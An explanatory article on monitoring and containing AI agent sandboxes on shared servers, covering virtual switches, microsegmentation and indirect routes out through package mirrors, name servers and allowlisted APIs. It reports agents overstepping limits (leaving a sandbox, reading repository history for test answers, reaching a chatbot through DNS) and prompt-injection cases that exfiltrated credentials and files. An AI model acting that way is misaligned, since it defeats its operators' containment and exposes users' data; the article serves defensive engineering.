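# Security monitoring of AI agents in virtualised shared infrastructure

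## Physical segmentation, virtual machines and AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, that chooses and carries out a series of actions. Because some of those actions may do damage, organisations usually confine the agent's code to a sandbox, a restricted environment that is often a virtual machine or a container. One physical server can hold many sandboxes, which share its processors, network connection and often its storage. Security monitoring means recording what such systems do and examining the records to detect misuse and find out who or what was responsible. Many monitoring tools originated in data centres where each machine did one job and had its own network cable, and they depend on features that shared servers lack.

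### What physical segmentation gives a monitor

Network segmentation divides a network into zones and limits the connections between them. Each zone is a group of systems under one network policy. Office computers might form one zone, for example, and database servers another. Under physical segmentation, the zones consist of different machines, cables and switches, with a firewall between them. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), a planning guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes traditional segments as coarse divisions that closely follow the physical layout. Administrators write static rules for them, mostly by hand, and firewalls, routers and switches accept or reject connections by comparing network addresses with those rules. Traditional segmentation was often partly virtual, because many networks also used virtual local area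 networks, which group switch ports by label instead of by location.

Suppose that a firewall log shows a connection at three in the morning from an internal address to an unfamiliar server on the internet. An analyst looks up the address in the inventory and finds that it belongs to the payroll database. The payroll database has no reason to contact anything outside, so the analyst treats the entry as a probable intrusion. That short piece of reasoning works only if three things are true of the network:

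1. The crossing assumption: all traffic between two zones passes a known point, where a device can inspect, record or block it.
2. The address assumption: a network address identifies one machine, and goes on identifying that machine for as long as anyone needs the record.
3. The role assumption: a machine's job rarely changes, so a rule or a description of normal behaviour written today will still fit next month.

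CISA's account of traditional networks relies on all of these assumptions, though it does not list them in this form. In that account, security devices sit at the boundaries between segments, and the rules are static and refer to addresses. In *When Virtual is Harder than Real* (2005), written when virtual machines were just spreading through ordinary organisations, Garfinkel and Rosenblum argued that security architectures often assume that the number, configuration and location of machines change in predictable and controlled ways. Many sites tracked ownership with only a list of hardware addresses, employee names and office numbers, and without such a list staff could hardly tell whom to call when a machine misbehaved.

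Physical networks never met these conditions perfectly. The crossing assumption covers only traffic between zones, and CISA notes that a traditional network might place every server in a data centre in a single segment, where an intruder on one compromised machine can move to the others without passing a checkpoint. Garfinkel and Rosenblum mention laptops, which carried infections past the firewall when people brought them inside, and computers with two operating systems, which changed on the network depending on which system was running. In 2005 these were exceptions that administrators could handle one at a time, but Garfinkel and Rosenblum worried that virtual machines would make them common.

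### What virtual workloads share

A workload is a program or job, together with its virtual machine or container, treated as one unit for security purposes. A hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines on one server and keeps them apart. Each virtual machine has its own operating system and behaves like a complete computer, but they all share the server's processors, memory chips and network cards and depend on the same hypervisor.

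Operators could in principle keep physical segmentation and virtualise within each segment. *Secure Virtual Network Configuration for Virtual Machine (VM) Protection* (Chandramouli, 2016), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as the earliest approach, in which applications of different sensitivity ran on different servers, the servers were connected to different physical switches, and firewall rules governed traffic between the switches. Configuration and monitoring were easy because sensitive and less sensitive traffic ran on separate equipment. But the approach was expensive, because a server reserved for one level of sensitivity cannot take other work when it is idle, and operators cannot move a virtual machine to whichever server has room. The economic reason for virtualising was to use hardware fully, so operators have an incentive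 to mix workloads of different sensitivity.

When different workloads share a server, part of the network runs in software. Each virtual machine has at least one virtual network card, which connects to a virtual switch. The virtual switch is a program inside the hypervisor that passes packets among the virtual machines on the server, and between them and the server's physical network cards. Workloads on one server therefore share the virtual switch and the few physical cables leaving the server.

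Containers share more than virtual machines do, because every container on a host uses the host's operating-system kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices. NIST's *Application Container Security Guide* describes containers as a form of operating-system virtualisation combined with software packaging. Each container is an isolated group of processes with its own view of files and network. A microVM is a compromise between the two designs. It is a virtual machine with very few emulated devices, built to start fast and expose little to attack. Kata Containers, an open-source project, runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines of this kind. Each workload then has a private kernel and shares only the hypervisor and the hardware, which isolates it better than a shared kernel would. Engineers from Ant Group, Google and NVIDIA discussed the project in a panel that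 Superuser reported in April 2026.

The management plane sits above all of these and consists of the consoles, interfaces and accounts that create, change and delete workloads. Someone who controls it can alter any workload in the installation, whichever server it runs on. CISA observes that the management network is often particularly trusted and should have correspondingly strict controls and monitoring. Chandramouli recommends encrypting management traffic and giving it its own virtual switch, physical network cards and physical connections, so that it is segmented physically as well as virtually.

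Virtualisation weakens the assumption that a network address identifies a particular machine. Garfinkel and Rosenblum noted that virtual machines often chose a hardware address at random, and that several could share one switch port, so closing the port to stop one would cut off the others. Infected machines could appear briefly, infect others and disappear before anyone identified an owner. Containers turn over even faster, and TechBeacon's summary of NIST's advice notes that their network addresses change continuously as the controlling software adds copies and spreads the load. A physical firewall can keep up only if someone manually updates its record of where each virtual machine is, a process Chandramouli calls error-prone.

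The older practice of identifying a machine from its network address alone no longer works, but the information still exists. The hypervisor and the management plane need a record of which workload is on which server in order to run it. Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed moving firewalls, virus scanning and ownership records out of the individual machines and into the virtualisation layer, where an administrator could attach an identity to each virtual machine.

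### How an AI agent runs

An agent's language model produces text and cannot execute anything by itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent turns that text into actions. Surrounding software, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool, for instance to run a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness executes the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user. A single turn, from the user's message to the reply, can include hundreds of tool calls.

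The sandbox may enclose only part of the execution step. In Codex, according to Bolin, OpenAI's sandbox applies to the command-line tool that comes with the product. Tools that a user adds from other servers run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. A complete record of what happened in the sandbox can therefore omit some of what the agent did.

Developers also differ on where to put the harness. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three arrangements for the company's own agents. Code that Claude writes in the chat product runs on Anthropic's servers in a container hardened with gVisor, a layer that itself handles many of the requests meant for the kernel, and the files last for one session. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, runs on the user's own computer in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, with network access off by default. Claude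 Cowork, a product for general office work, uses a full virtual machine on the user's desktop. In Cowork's first version, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine along with the code. Anthropic later moved the loop outside and left code execution inside, because the whole product became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. With the loop outside, the model's requests and the effects of its code arise in different places, so an investigator has to match them up.

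A conventional server program is much easier to describe in advance than an AI agent. In the Superuser panel, Zvonko Kaiser of NVIDIA said that microservices, the small single-purpose programs that make up many modern applications, have a "static profile", meaning that their operators know which databases and interfaces they contact. An agent's path depends on the prompt, the results of its earlier actions and sometimes memory from previous sessions. Its sandbox may keep the same inventory label for a year while the activity inside changes from hour to hour, so the role assumption has little basis.

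The agent also runs code that did not exist a moment earlier. A list of approved programs can include the Python interpreter but not the script that the agent has just written for it to run. Xu Wang, the founder of Kata Containers, concluded that operators cannot guarantee the safety of such code and should isolate it from their infrastructure. He compared it with the code that strangers run in public clouds. That problem is older than AI agents, and cloud companies have long experience with it. Janet Kuo of Google added that an agent which only summarises text may be fine in a standard container. The difficulty grows with the agent's tools, such as a command line or a network connection.

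Many copies of one model can run at once, each for a short time. Hema Bontha of NVIDIA described an agent's life as a loop of deploying, executing and killing, and Kuo reported that more and more people run several agents that communicate with one another. Copies with similar tasks may well make similar requests within the same few minutes. An observer who sees only the traffic then has to tell apart workloads that look nearly identical, some of which may no longer exist.

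An agent that does harm also differs from a human intruder because it starts inside the system, with a working sandbox, permitted tools and a legitimate assignment. It doesn't have to break in, so it may not leave the signs that an intruder often does, such as a login from an unfamiliar place. Anthropic separates harm from agents into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attack from outside. Its examples of misbehaviour involve no hostile purpose. Its models have left a sandbox to complete a task, and have searched the history of a code repository for the answers to a programming test. The company believes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal. This is a developer's account of its own systems, and it shows that such behaviour occurs but includes no figures for how often.

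The categories can also overlap. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher posing as an attacker persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prepared prompt that included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. Here an outsider supplied the purpose, an employee supplied the permissions and the agent carried out the steps. The agent's own safeguards are based on the user's intent, and Anthropic concluded that they had nothing unusual to detect because the instruction came from the user.

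### An invented example: two servers and twenty sandboxes

The following installation is invented, but it has the features that matter in real ones and is small enough for the reader to follow a single connection from end to end.

| Component | Function and permitted connections |
|---|---|
| Servers A and B | Each runs a hypervisor, one virtual switch and ten agent sandboxes, numbered A1 to A10 and B1 to B10. |
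| Package mirror | Keeps copies of software packages. All twenty sandboxes may request packages from it, and it may fetch missing ones from the internet. |
| Shared storage system | Holds task files and results for all twenty sandboxes. |
| Management network | Carries administrators' commands to both hypervisors, the mirror and the storage system. The sandboxes have no permitted route to it. |
| Firewall | Stands between this zone and the internet. It lets the mirror out, refuses direct connections from the sandboxes and records both. |

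The servers, the mirror and the storage system belong to one zone. Each sandbox is a microVM that runs one agent's code, while the model runs elsewhere. Using containers instead of microVMs would mean more sharing inside each server, but the network layout would stay the same.

In an ordinary task, the agent in A3 might have to analyse a set of measurements using code that needs a statistics library. A3 requests the library from the mirror, which has no copy, so the mirror fetches one from the internet through the firewall and passes it on. The code then reads the measurements from shared storage and writes its results back, and the management plane deletes A3. The firewall logs only one connection for the whole task, with the mirror's address as the source. Twenty physical machines would also occupy twenty ports on a physical switch, whereas the servers here need only two ports for all the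 traffic from the twenty sandboxes.

The layout resembles one that OpenAI described in its August 2026 technical report on an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's research environment gave each training or evaluation run its own container and controlled the network boundary separately from the container. Internal package mirrors improved reliability and let agents install software without contacting public sources directly. Depending on the workload, OpenAI intended some runs to have no internet or tool access, while others could reach web content through a central cache, which the invented example leaves out. OpenAI meant these controls to address risks including uncontrolled outbound traffic and "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions".

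## Network traffic inside a shared host

In the invented installation, the firewall sits between the zone and the internet, so it records only traffic that enters or leaves the zone. The twenty sandboxes can also send packets to one another. Such traffic between workloads inside a data centre is called east-west traffic. Whether a physical device can record it depends on which server each sandbox runs on.

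### The path of a packet

When code in sandbox A3 opens a connection to sandbox A7 on the same server, the packets follow a route that Chandramouli describes. Each packet leaves A3 through the sandbox's virtual network card and enters a port on the virtual switch inside the hypervisor. A7 uses another port on the same switch, so the switch forwards the packet there, and A7's virtual network card receives it. The packet never reaches a physical network card, so no cable, physical switch or physical firewall carries it.

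A connection from A3 to B7 starts the same way, but the virtual switch on server A has no port for B7, so it sends the packet to its uplink port. The packet then passes through a physical network card and the physical network to server B, where another virtual switch delivers it. A network tap, which copies everything passing along a cable, can record the packet to B7 but not the one to A7.

NIST's *Guide to Security for Full Virtualization Technologies* gives an example of how an organisation can lose sight of this traffic without changing any rules. The organisation runs a public web server and an internal database on separate computers, and it monitors the switch between them for signs of an attack on the database. It then moves both onto one hypervisor, where they communicate over the hypervisor's faster internal network. The monitoring equipment still works, but the traffic no longer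 reaches it, so the organisation cannot monitor the connection unless the hypervisor can do so itself.

Some organisations avoid this by sending traffic between virtual machines out to the physical network and back. NIST points out that the server then needs several network interfaces and that communication may become much slower, though the organisation can keep its existing tools and policies.

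In Google's managed service for Kubernetes, a system that places and runs containers across many servers, a packet between two containers on the same server normally stays on that server, according to Google Cloud's *Setting up intranode visibility*. The customer's flow logs, firewall rules and packet copying therefore don't apply to it. The intranode visibility setting makes them apply by sending the packet out through Google's virtual network and straight back to the same server. The setting is on by default in Autopilot clusters, where Google manages more of the configuration, and off by default in Standard clusters. The security company Tenable tells administrators to turn it on in its configuration check *5.6.1 Enable VPC Flow Logs and Intranode Visibility*. Turning it on in an existing cluster requires recreating the cluster's servers, which can interrupt running work. In clusters with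 several networks, the setting covers only the default one.

### Counting the visible pairs

Twenty sandboxes make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Servers A and B each hold ten sandboxes, which make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs per server, so 90 pairs share a server. The other 100 pairs have one sandbox on each server. A tap on the cable between the servers can therefore record traffic from at most 100 of the 190 pairs. A monitor at the zone firewall records none, because both sandboxes in every pair are inside the zone.

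The proportion of sandbox pairs that share a server depends on how densely the operator packs the servers. If each server holds *m* of the installation's *n* sandboxes, the proportion is (*m* − 1)/(*n* − 1). For the two servers, that is 9/19, or about 47 per cent. Ten servers with ten sandboxes each would make 4,950 pairs, of which 450, or about 9 per cent, share a server. If the original twenty sandboxes were all moved onto one larger server, the tap would capture none of the traffic between them.

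This measure may make a large installation look safer than it is, because it counts possible connections, not the traffic each one carries. Communication within a server is faster, so an operator has a reason to place sandboxes that work together on the same machine. The tap may then miss the traffic between the busiest pairs.

### Dividing the virtual network

Operators can divide a virtual network in several ways, which Chandramouli's NIST guide orders roughly by how well they scale. The simplest is to reserve separate servers for workloads of different sensitivity, but this also wastes the most hardware.

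Another approach keeps the workloads on one server but connects them to different virtual switches. Each has its own route to a physical switch, and a firewall controls traffic between the physical switches. Hypervisors do not allow virtual switches to connect directly, which keeps workloads on different switches apart. The drawback, according to Chandramouli, is that the server needs one virtual switch for every sensitivity level, and a virtual machine can move to another server only if the right switch there has a free port. A distributed virtual switch, which acts as one large switch across many servers, removes that obstacle to moving virtual machines.

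Virtual local area networks, or VLANs, scale further. The virtual switch adds a numerical tag to each outgoing packet according to the port it came from, and delivers an incoming packet only to a port with the same tag. A group can then extend across many servers. The tag has 12 bits, which limits a data centre to about 4,000 groups. The physical switches must also have matching settings, but these can stop matching as virtual machines move. A physical switch may then send some packets out through all of its ports.

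Overlay networks remove most of the dependence on the physical switches. The hypervisor wraps each packet from a virtual machine in an outer packet, which carries the addresses of the sending and receiving hypervisors. In VXLAN, a common form of overlay, the outer packet also carries a 24-bit group number, enough for about 16 million groups. Chandramouli recommends overlays for data centres with hundreds of servers and thousands of virtual machines. Overlays need large tables that match each virtual machine to its current hypervisor, and a central controller to maintain those tables.

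An overlay also changes what a tap records. In the example, all 100 pairs that cross the cable would appear as traffic between the addresses of server A and server B until the monitoring tool removed the wrapper. Chandramouli counts it as an advantage that a physical firewall needs to permit only the overlay's port to let all the virtual machines communicate, but a firewall that reads only the wrapper treats every workload the same.

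These methods all separate groups of workloads but don't restrict traffic within a group. The twenty sandboxes in the example belong to one group, so any of them can contact any other. An operator who wants to control those connections needs a firewall that can intercept them. Chandramouli compares three kinds of firewall.

| Firewall | How it works | Stated advantages | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
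| Physical | The server sends traffic between its virtual machines out to a dedicated device, which returns what the rules permit. | Mature products with sophisticated rules | Delay from the detour, known as hairpinning; poor integration with the software that manages the virtual machines |
| Subnet-level virtual | A dedicated virtual machine filters traffic between parts of the virtual network. | No detour outside the server; easy to deploy | Takes computing power from other workloads; rules do not follow a virtual machine that moves |
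| Kernel-based virtual | A module in the hypervisor filters traffic between each virtual network card and the virtual switch. | Fast; a hostile virtual machine cannot alter it; rules move with the virtual machine | Not available for every hypervisor; some management tools cannot work with it |

In the example, a subnet-level firewall would not filter traffic between any of the 190 pairs of sandboxes, because all twenty sandboxes are in the same subnet. A kernel-based firewall would filter traffic between all of them, whichever server they were on. A physical firewall could also cover all 190 pairs, but only if both servers sent even their internal traffic out to it.

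### Port mirroring

A firewall can apply rules to a packet without keeping a copy for anyone to examine. According to *Extending Network Security into Virtualized Infrastructure* (Chandramouli, Feldman and Witte, 2016), a short summary of the NIST guide, firewalls ensure that traffic conforms to the organisation's rules, but identifying harmful traffic requires a separate program that receives copies of the packets. Port mirroring makes these copies.

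Early virtual switches offered only a crude way to monitor traffic between virtual machines on the same host. An administrator could put a group of ports into promiscuous mode, which let every virtual machine in the group read the others' traffic. If those machines ran agents, each agent could read its neighbours' communications, which would be a worse problem than the lack of monitoring. Later switches can copy traffic from one chosen port to another, so the analysis program can run in its own virtual machine or on a separate computer. Chandramouli advises operators to copy traffic in both directions and favours switches that can send the copies outside the host, because monitoring tools for physical networks are generally more robust and have more features.

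Mirroring the ports of all twenty sandboxes would make traffic between all 190 pairs visible. Traffic between A3 and A7 normally stays inside the server, but a copy sent to an outside computer has to travel over a cable. Analysing the copies on the server avoids this but leaves less processor time for the sandboxes. NIST warned that monitoring large volumes of traffic through a hypervisor could slow the hypervisor or even interrupt its service. The interfaces that give a monitoring machine a full view of the network might also give attackers a new way to observe it.

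NIST published Chandramouli's guide in March 2016, and a March 2026 copy of its catalogue entry shows no revision or withdrawal. Google's setting shows that the guide's account of the packet's route is still sound. But the guide deals with virtual machines and does not discuss containers, and it excludes the protection of stored data and of the machines themselves. NIST has since published other guidance on modern networks, including *Guide to a Secure Enterprise Network Landscape* (2022), which responds to cloud services and applications made of many small programs. CISA's 2025 list of relevant federal documents includes that newer guide but not Chandramouli's. The 2016 guide is still reliable on how virtual networks work and where a firewall can go, but readers will need another source for current practice with containers.

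### How microsegmentation works

Microsegmentation means setting network policy for each workload instead of for each zone. An operator could write a rule that lets A3 contact only the package mirror and the storage system, even though A3 shares a server with nine other sandboxes. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025) distinguishes this from an older practice of the same name, in which administrators divided the network into smaller address ranges and maintained more rules by hand. The newer form takes account of attributes of the connection, such as the requester's identity and the condition of its device.

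A rule follows a workload because it refers to a label instead of an address:

1. The management plane creates a sandbox and gives it a label, such as "agent sandbox".
2. An administrator writes a rule for the label, for instance that agent sandboxes may contact the package mirror.
3. Control software works out which workloads currently have the label and sends the necessary instructions to the servers.
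4. When a sandbox moves or a new one replaces it, the control software updates the instructions, and the administrator's rule stays as it was.

There are two common ways to carry out the third step. A kernel-based virtual firewall attaches the rule to the workload's virtual network card, so the rule travels with the card. Cilium, a networking system for Kubernetes, runs an agent program on each server that installs small, checked programs in the Linux kernel through a facility called eBPF. Cilium also keeps a map from each workload's current address to its security identity. *Meshlib* (Mostafaei and Van Liempd, 2026) cites surveys in which more than 60 per cent of Kubernetes clusters used Cilium. Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed in 2005 that the virtualisation layer should keep track of each machine's identity, and both methods achieve much of this.

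CISA lists five places where an organisation can enforce such rules, and expects most organisations to combine several:

- Network devices can reuse existing equipment but may have little information about the workloads behind an address.
- Software on each endpoint has that information, but someone must install and maintain it everywhere.
- Container systems fit well with automated deployment, though a solution may work with only one of them.
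- Hypervisors suit virtual machines, provided that the organisation manages the underlying hardware.
- Cloud providers' own controls work closely with the provider's services and may be hard to take elsewhere.

Placing a network control in the hypervisor rather than inside an agent's sandbox also keeps it out of reach of the agent's code. Some operators move the control further away, onto a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor.

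CISA recommends introducing microsegmentation gradually. An organisation chooses a group of systems, often starting with those that are easy to change. It identifies everything those systems depend on, selects a policy and deploys it, then repeats the process for the next group. Before blocking anything, the organisation can run the policy in a permissive mode, in which violations raise an alert but the traffic still passes. The alerts can reveal dependencies that the organisation missed. One organisation in CISA's examples used this mode to refine its rules over time before putting them into production. The examples describe the order of work and show that the method is practicable, but they include no figures for intrusions prevented, so they don't show how much it helps.

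CISA advises that small segments restrict an intruder's movement better than large ones, which need more monitoring to compensate, but are harder to develop and maintain. It treats microsegmentation as an addition to other defences, not a replacement for them. CISA also asks organisations to work out how an adversary might get around a segment and to monitor any route they cannot block completely.

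### Stale labels and short-lived sandboxes

A label is useful only while it describes the workload correctly. Suppose an operator uses a label to give a sandbox access to a customer database for one task, then reuses the label for unrelated tasks. Every new sandbox with that label inherits the access, and the control software correctly applies a rule that nobody would now approve. Address-based firewalls have a similar problem when a rule remains after the server it was written for is gone. With labels, one outdated rule can apply to every copy that the management plane creates.

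Delays in updating the control software's address map cause a different kind of error. Suppose the management plane deletes A3 and gives its address to a new sandbox two seconds later, but server B doesn't receive the updated map for another second. During that second, B treats the new sandbox as A3 and may grant it A3's permissions. If all sandboxes have the same permissions, the mistake doesn't affect access, but a log that contains only addresses may still attribute the new sandbox's first connections to A3.

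Mostafaei and Van Liempd built Meshlib with such delays in mind. It extends Cilium to check requests inside the receiving application. Its protocol keeps addresses matched to identities and distributes new rules over a connection that stays open for the workload's lifetime. The application takes over the checking only after it has installed and confirmed the current rules. Until then, the older checking program, which runs separately on the server, continues to handle the traffic. This order prevents gaps in checking when a workload starts, when its rules change and when it shuts down. Operators of thousands of short-lived sandboxes need a similar guarantee, because a sandbox that exists for twenty seconds spends much of that time starting and stopping.

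Sandboxes' short lives also make it harder to set the rules. CISA suggests building the first list of a system's dependencies by tracking its communications. That works for a payroll database, which can run in permissive mode for a month. An individual sandbox disappears long before it has produced a useful history, so the operator has to combine records from many sandboxes that began with the same configuration. Even then, the combined history may omit connections that an unusual task will legitimately need, and it may include some that no sandbox should have made. It is more reliable to start with the few services that the sandboxes require and refuse everything else.

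The same shortage of data affects systems that automatically look for unusual traffic. *Micro-Segmentation Anomaly Detection in Zero-Trust Software-Defined Network Fabrics* (2026) identifies scarce data in each segment and the need to keep false alarms rare as main difficulties of monitoring by microsegment. A false alarm may lead the system to isolate a harmless workload. The proposed method is meant to learn patterns across the whole network and within each segment at the same time, without a separate model for every segment.

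Encryption limits what an operator can learn even from a perfect copy of the traffic. Mirrored packets still show which addresses communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged, but the analysis program cannot read the requests without the keys. Rules based on labels still work because they do not depend on the contents. To examine the contents, the operator needs a check where the data is decrypted. This could be at a proxy, a program that sits between the two parties, decrypts the request and passes it on, or at the receiving service, which has to decrypt the request anyway.

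### What microsegmentation restores

Microsegmentation gives operators more control over which pairs of workloads can communicate than they had when they separated workloads physically. Twenty physical machines in one zone could communicate freely without passing through the zone firewall. With a rule at each virtual network card, an operator can block all 190 connections between twenty sandboxes and allow only the 40 connections the sandboxes need, one from each sandbox to the mirror and one from each to the storage system.

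Refusing the other connections also makes monitoring easier. If no sandbox has a reason to contact another, any attempt is worth investigating, and the analyst can recognise it without a model of normal behaviour. This advantage disappears if the operator wants agents to work together over the network, as a growing number of operators do. Some of the 190 connections are then legitimate, and the analyst has to judge the traffic on them.

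A permitted connection can carry a harmful request. Mostafaei and Van Liempd give the example of a login service that must contact a user-management service to check a password and retrieve the corresponding account. The user-management service can also create accounts, so an intruder who takes over the login service can use the existing connection to create an account for later use. A rule that specifies only addresses and ports cannot distinguish these requests, because they all go to the same port on the same service.

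The remedy is a rule that also specifies the kind of request. Such a rule might let the login service retrieve an account but not create one. Cilium supports these rules by sending the traffic through a proxy on the server. The proxy interprets each request, compares it with the rules and reassembles it before passing it on, and the receiving application then interprets it again. In measurements by Mostafaei and Van Liempd, switching from connection rules to request rules roughly tripled both the delay and the processor time. Interpreting the requests accounted for 62 to 77 per cent of the added delay.

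Meshlib avoids the repetition by checking the request after the receiving application has interpreted it. In its developers' own test, with 126 rules across 37 services, it had the lowest delay of the systems compared, including Cilium without the extension. The developers report that earlier work by other researchers also found interpretation to be the main overhead of a proxy. The design suits agent sandboxes in one respect, because the check runs in the service that receives the request and not in the sandbox that sends it. The operator has to add a library to that service, which may be impossible with another company's software. In that case, Meshlib uses the ordinary proxy.

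Physical segmentation also did not stop harmful requests on permitted connections. A physical firewall with the same address-and-port rule would have let the login service create accounts. This weakness was easier to tolerate when each machine had a narrow, stable job. An "agent sandbox" can be used for almost any task, so an analyst can infer little from the label about which requests to expect.

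Physical segmentation also made the firewall more independent than a rule in the hypervisor is. A dedicated firewall keeps working if an intruder takes control of one of the servers behind it. A kernel-based virtual firewall resists interference from the virtual machines, but it depends on the same hypervisor as they do. NIST calls the hypervisor a single point of security failure for all its virtual machines, and if it is compromised, the firewall rules between them fail too. Someone who controls the management plane can change those rules without attacking the hypervisor.

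Request rules narrow the 40 permitted connections in the example, but they cannot resolve every case. A3 may request a software package it needs for its task from the mirror, and the request's method, destination and form may all be permitted. The mirror may then contact the internet on A3's behalf, which A3 is not allowed to do directly. A rule on traffic between A3 and the mirror does not control the mirror's connection to the internet.

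## Shared services and indirect routes out of a zone

The package mirror is a shared service, a system that many sandboxes are allowed to reach. So are caches, proxies and the servers that translate names into network addresses. Operators who forbid sandboxes from contacting one another or the internet usually still let them use these services, because the work depends on them. Each service can then become part of an indirect route, a path to a forbidden destination through a permitted one.

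### Direct and indirect reachability

A graph of the invented installation has a point for each of the 20 sandboxes, one for the mirror and one for the internet. An arrow runs from one point to another if data can pass that way over a permitted connection. If we ignore shared storage for now, each sandbox may contact only the mirror, which makes 20 permitted connections, and one more connects the mirror to the internet.

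A destination is directly reachable from A3 if an arrow leads straight to it. It is indirectly reachable if a chain of two or more arrows leads to it and every system along the chain passes on what it receives. Whether the mirror passes anything on depends on its software, which the network rules don't describe.

Suppose the mirror lets sandboxes upload packages as well as download them. If A3 uploads a file and A7 later downloads it, data has moved from A3 to A7 even though each sandbox contacted only the mirror, as the rules allow. Any of the 20 sandboxes can send data to any of the other 19, so the mirror creates 20 × 19 = 380 two-step routes, one for each ordered pair. In general, *n* permitted connections to a writable service create *n*(*n* − 1) routes, so a hundred sandboxes would have 9,900. Microsegmentation can block every direct connection between sandboxes without affecting any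 of these routes.

If sandboxes can make the mirror fetch from an address they choose, each one has a two-step route to the internet. Data can leave by this route as well as enter, because whoever runs the server at that address can read the request. The sandboxes can also reach one another again, since A3 can leave data at an outside site through the mirror and A7 can collect it the same way.

Operators may overlook some services that make outside requests on a sandbox's behalf, such as name servers. A name server that cannot answer a query forwards it to other name servers. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) cites an OpenAI report from September 2026 about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which the network filter did not cover.

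### Why an allowlist audit finds no violation

An egress allowlist is the list of destinations a workload may contact. To audit one, an administrator compares each logged connection with the list for the workload that made it. In the example, the sandboxes connect only to the mirror and the mirror connects only to the internet, and each destination is on the relevant list. The audit therefore finds no violation, even if A3 has just sent a file through the mirror to an outside server.

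The audit checks each arrow separately, but the operator intends that no sandbox should reach the internet through any chain of arrows. To check this, the administrator also needs to know what each service can do with a request, and then has to trace everything reachable from each sandbox.

Anthropic learned of a similar problem in Claude Cowork from an outside researcher's report. Cowork's allowlist had to include the address of Anthropic's API, because the product cannot work without it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to that account. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was on the allowlist, so the attacker obtained the files even though the sandbox had worked as designed.

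Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations but now describes it as a "capability grant", because permitting an address permits every function there. The company added a proxy that passes a request to the interface only if the request carries the session token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy also blocks headers that would make the server fetch something on the caller's behalf. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because the company's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

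### Closing the routes

An operator can close most of the routes through the mirror in five steps.

1. Make the service read-only for sandboxes. They can then download packages but not upload them, which removes the 380 upload routes.
2. Block administrative functions. A package server needs functions for changing settings, adding accounts and choosing where packages come from. A sandbox that could use them might turn uploads back on, so the first step depends on this one. In the example, administrators reach the mirror over the management network, and the mirror can refuse administrative requests from anywhere else. If it handles those requests on the same port as downloads, the operator needs request rules or a second port.
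3. Limit the service's own outbound access. The firewall can let the mirror contact one named package registry instead of the whole internet. A stricter operator chooses the packages in advance and has the mirror download them on a schedule, so that a request from a sandbox never causes an outside connection.
4. Give each workload, or each small group, a separate instance. Four groups of five sandboxes, each with its own writable mirror, would have 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 upload routes instead of 380. The costs are extra storage and repeated downloads. If the instances all write to one common disk, the routes between groups return.
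5. Set alerts for unusual behaviour by the service. A mirror does only one job, so an analyst can describe its normal behaviour in advance. An attempted upload, an administrative request from a sandbox or a connection to a new destination all deserve attention. The mirror also has to record which sandbox prompted each fetch, because the firewall log contains only the mirror's address.

The table counts the routes that remain under several configurations. It assumes the software has no flaws and ignores side effects, such as code in one sandbox detecting which packages the mirror already holds.

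| Configuration of the mirror | Ordered pairs of sandboxes with a route | Sandboxes with a route to the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts uploads and fetches from any address on request | 380 | 20 |
| Accepts uploads and never fetches on request | 380 | 0 |
| Read-only, fetches from any address on request | 380, through outside sites | 20 |
| One instance per sandbox, each fetching from any address | 380, through outside sites | 20 |
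| Read-only, fetches from one registry on request | 0 | 20, to that registry only |
| Read-only, downloads chosen packages on a schedule | 0 | 0 |

Read-only access and separate instances therefore achieve little if the mirror will still fetch from any address.

The mirror's software carries out the first two steps, so a flaw in it can undo both. The firewall's limit on outbound traffic keeps working even if an agent takes control of the mirror, and separate mirror instances limit how many other sandboxes the agent can then reach. A shared package repository was part of the route in OpenAI's 2026 incident.

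Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists several changes to the company's infrastructure, most of them made before July 2026. Computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate, and the company has retired some shared internal services. Anthropic gives no figures for what these changes prevented.

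### Tracekit Box

Tracekit Box, an open-source design that Ghosh of Cygnux Labs described in October 2026, moves decisions about outbound requests onto the host. Each agent job runs in its own microVM, which has no network card and can communicate only through a direct channel to its host. A proxy on the host handles all network requests. A separate program, the signer, applies a policy to each proposed action and keeps a signed record of the decision.

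When code in the microVM tries to open a connection, the request goes through these checks:

1. If the destination is on the allowlist, the proxy looks up its address and refuses it if it belongs to the host, a private network or a cloud provider's metadata service, which can hand out credentials. The proxy then asks the signer.
2. If the destination is not on the list, the proxy asks the signer first. If the signer agrees, a person on the host has two minutes to approve the connection. Only then does the proxy look up and check the address, because the lookup itself could carry data out.
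3. The proxy connects to the exact address it checked, so the name cannot lead somewhere else in the meantime.
4. For an encrypted web connection, the proxy confirms that the server named in the opening message is the one requested. It forwards nothing before that.

The real credentials stay on the host, and the microVM receives a placeholder for each one. When a request goes to a destination the operator has approved for that credential, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value in one specified header. It blocks the placeholder anywhere else in traffic it can read. An agent can therefore use a key without being able to copy it. If the signer stops responding, the proxy refuses all further connections.

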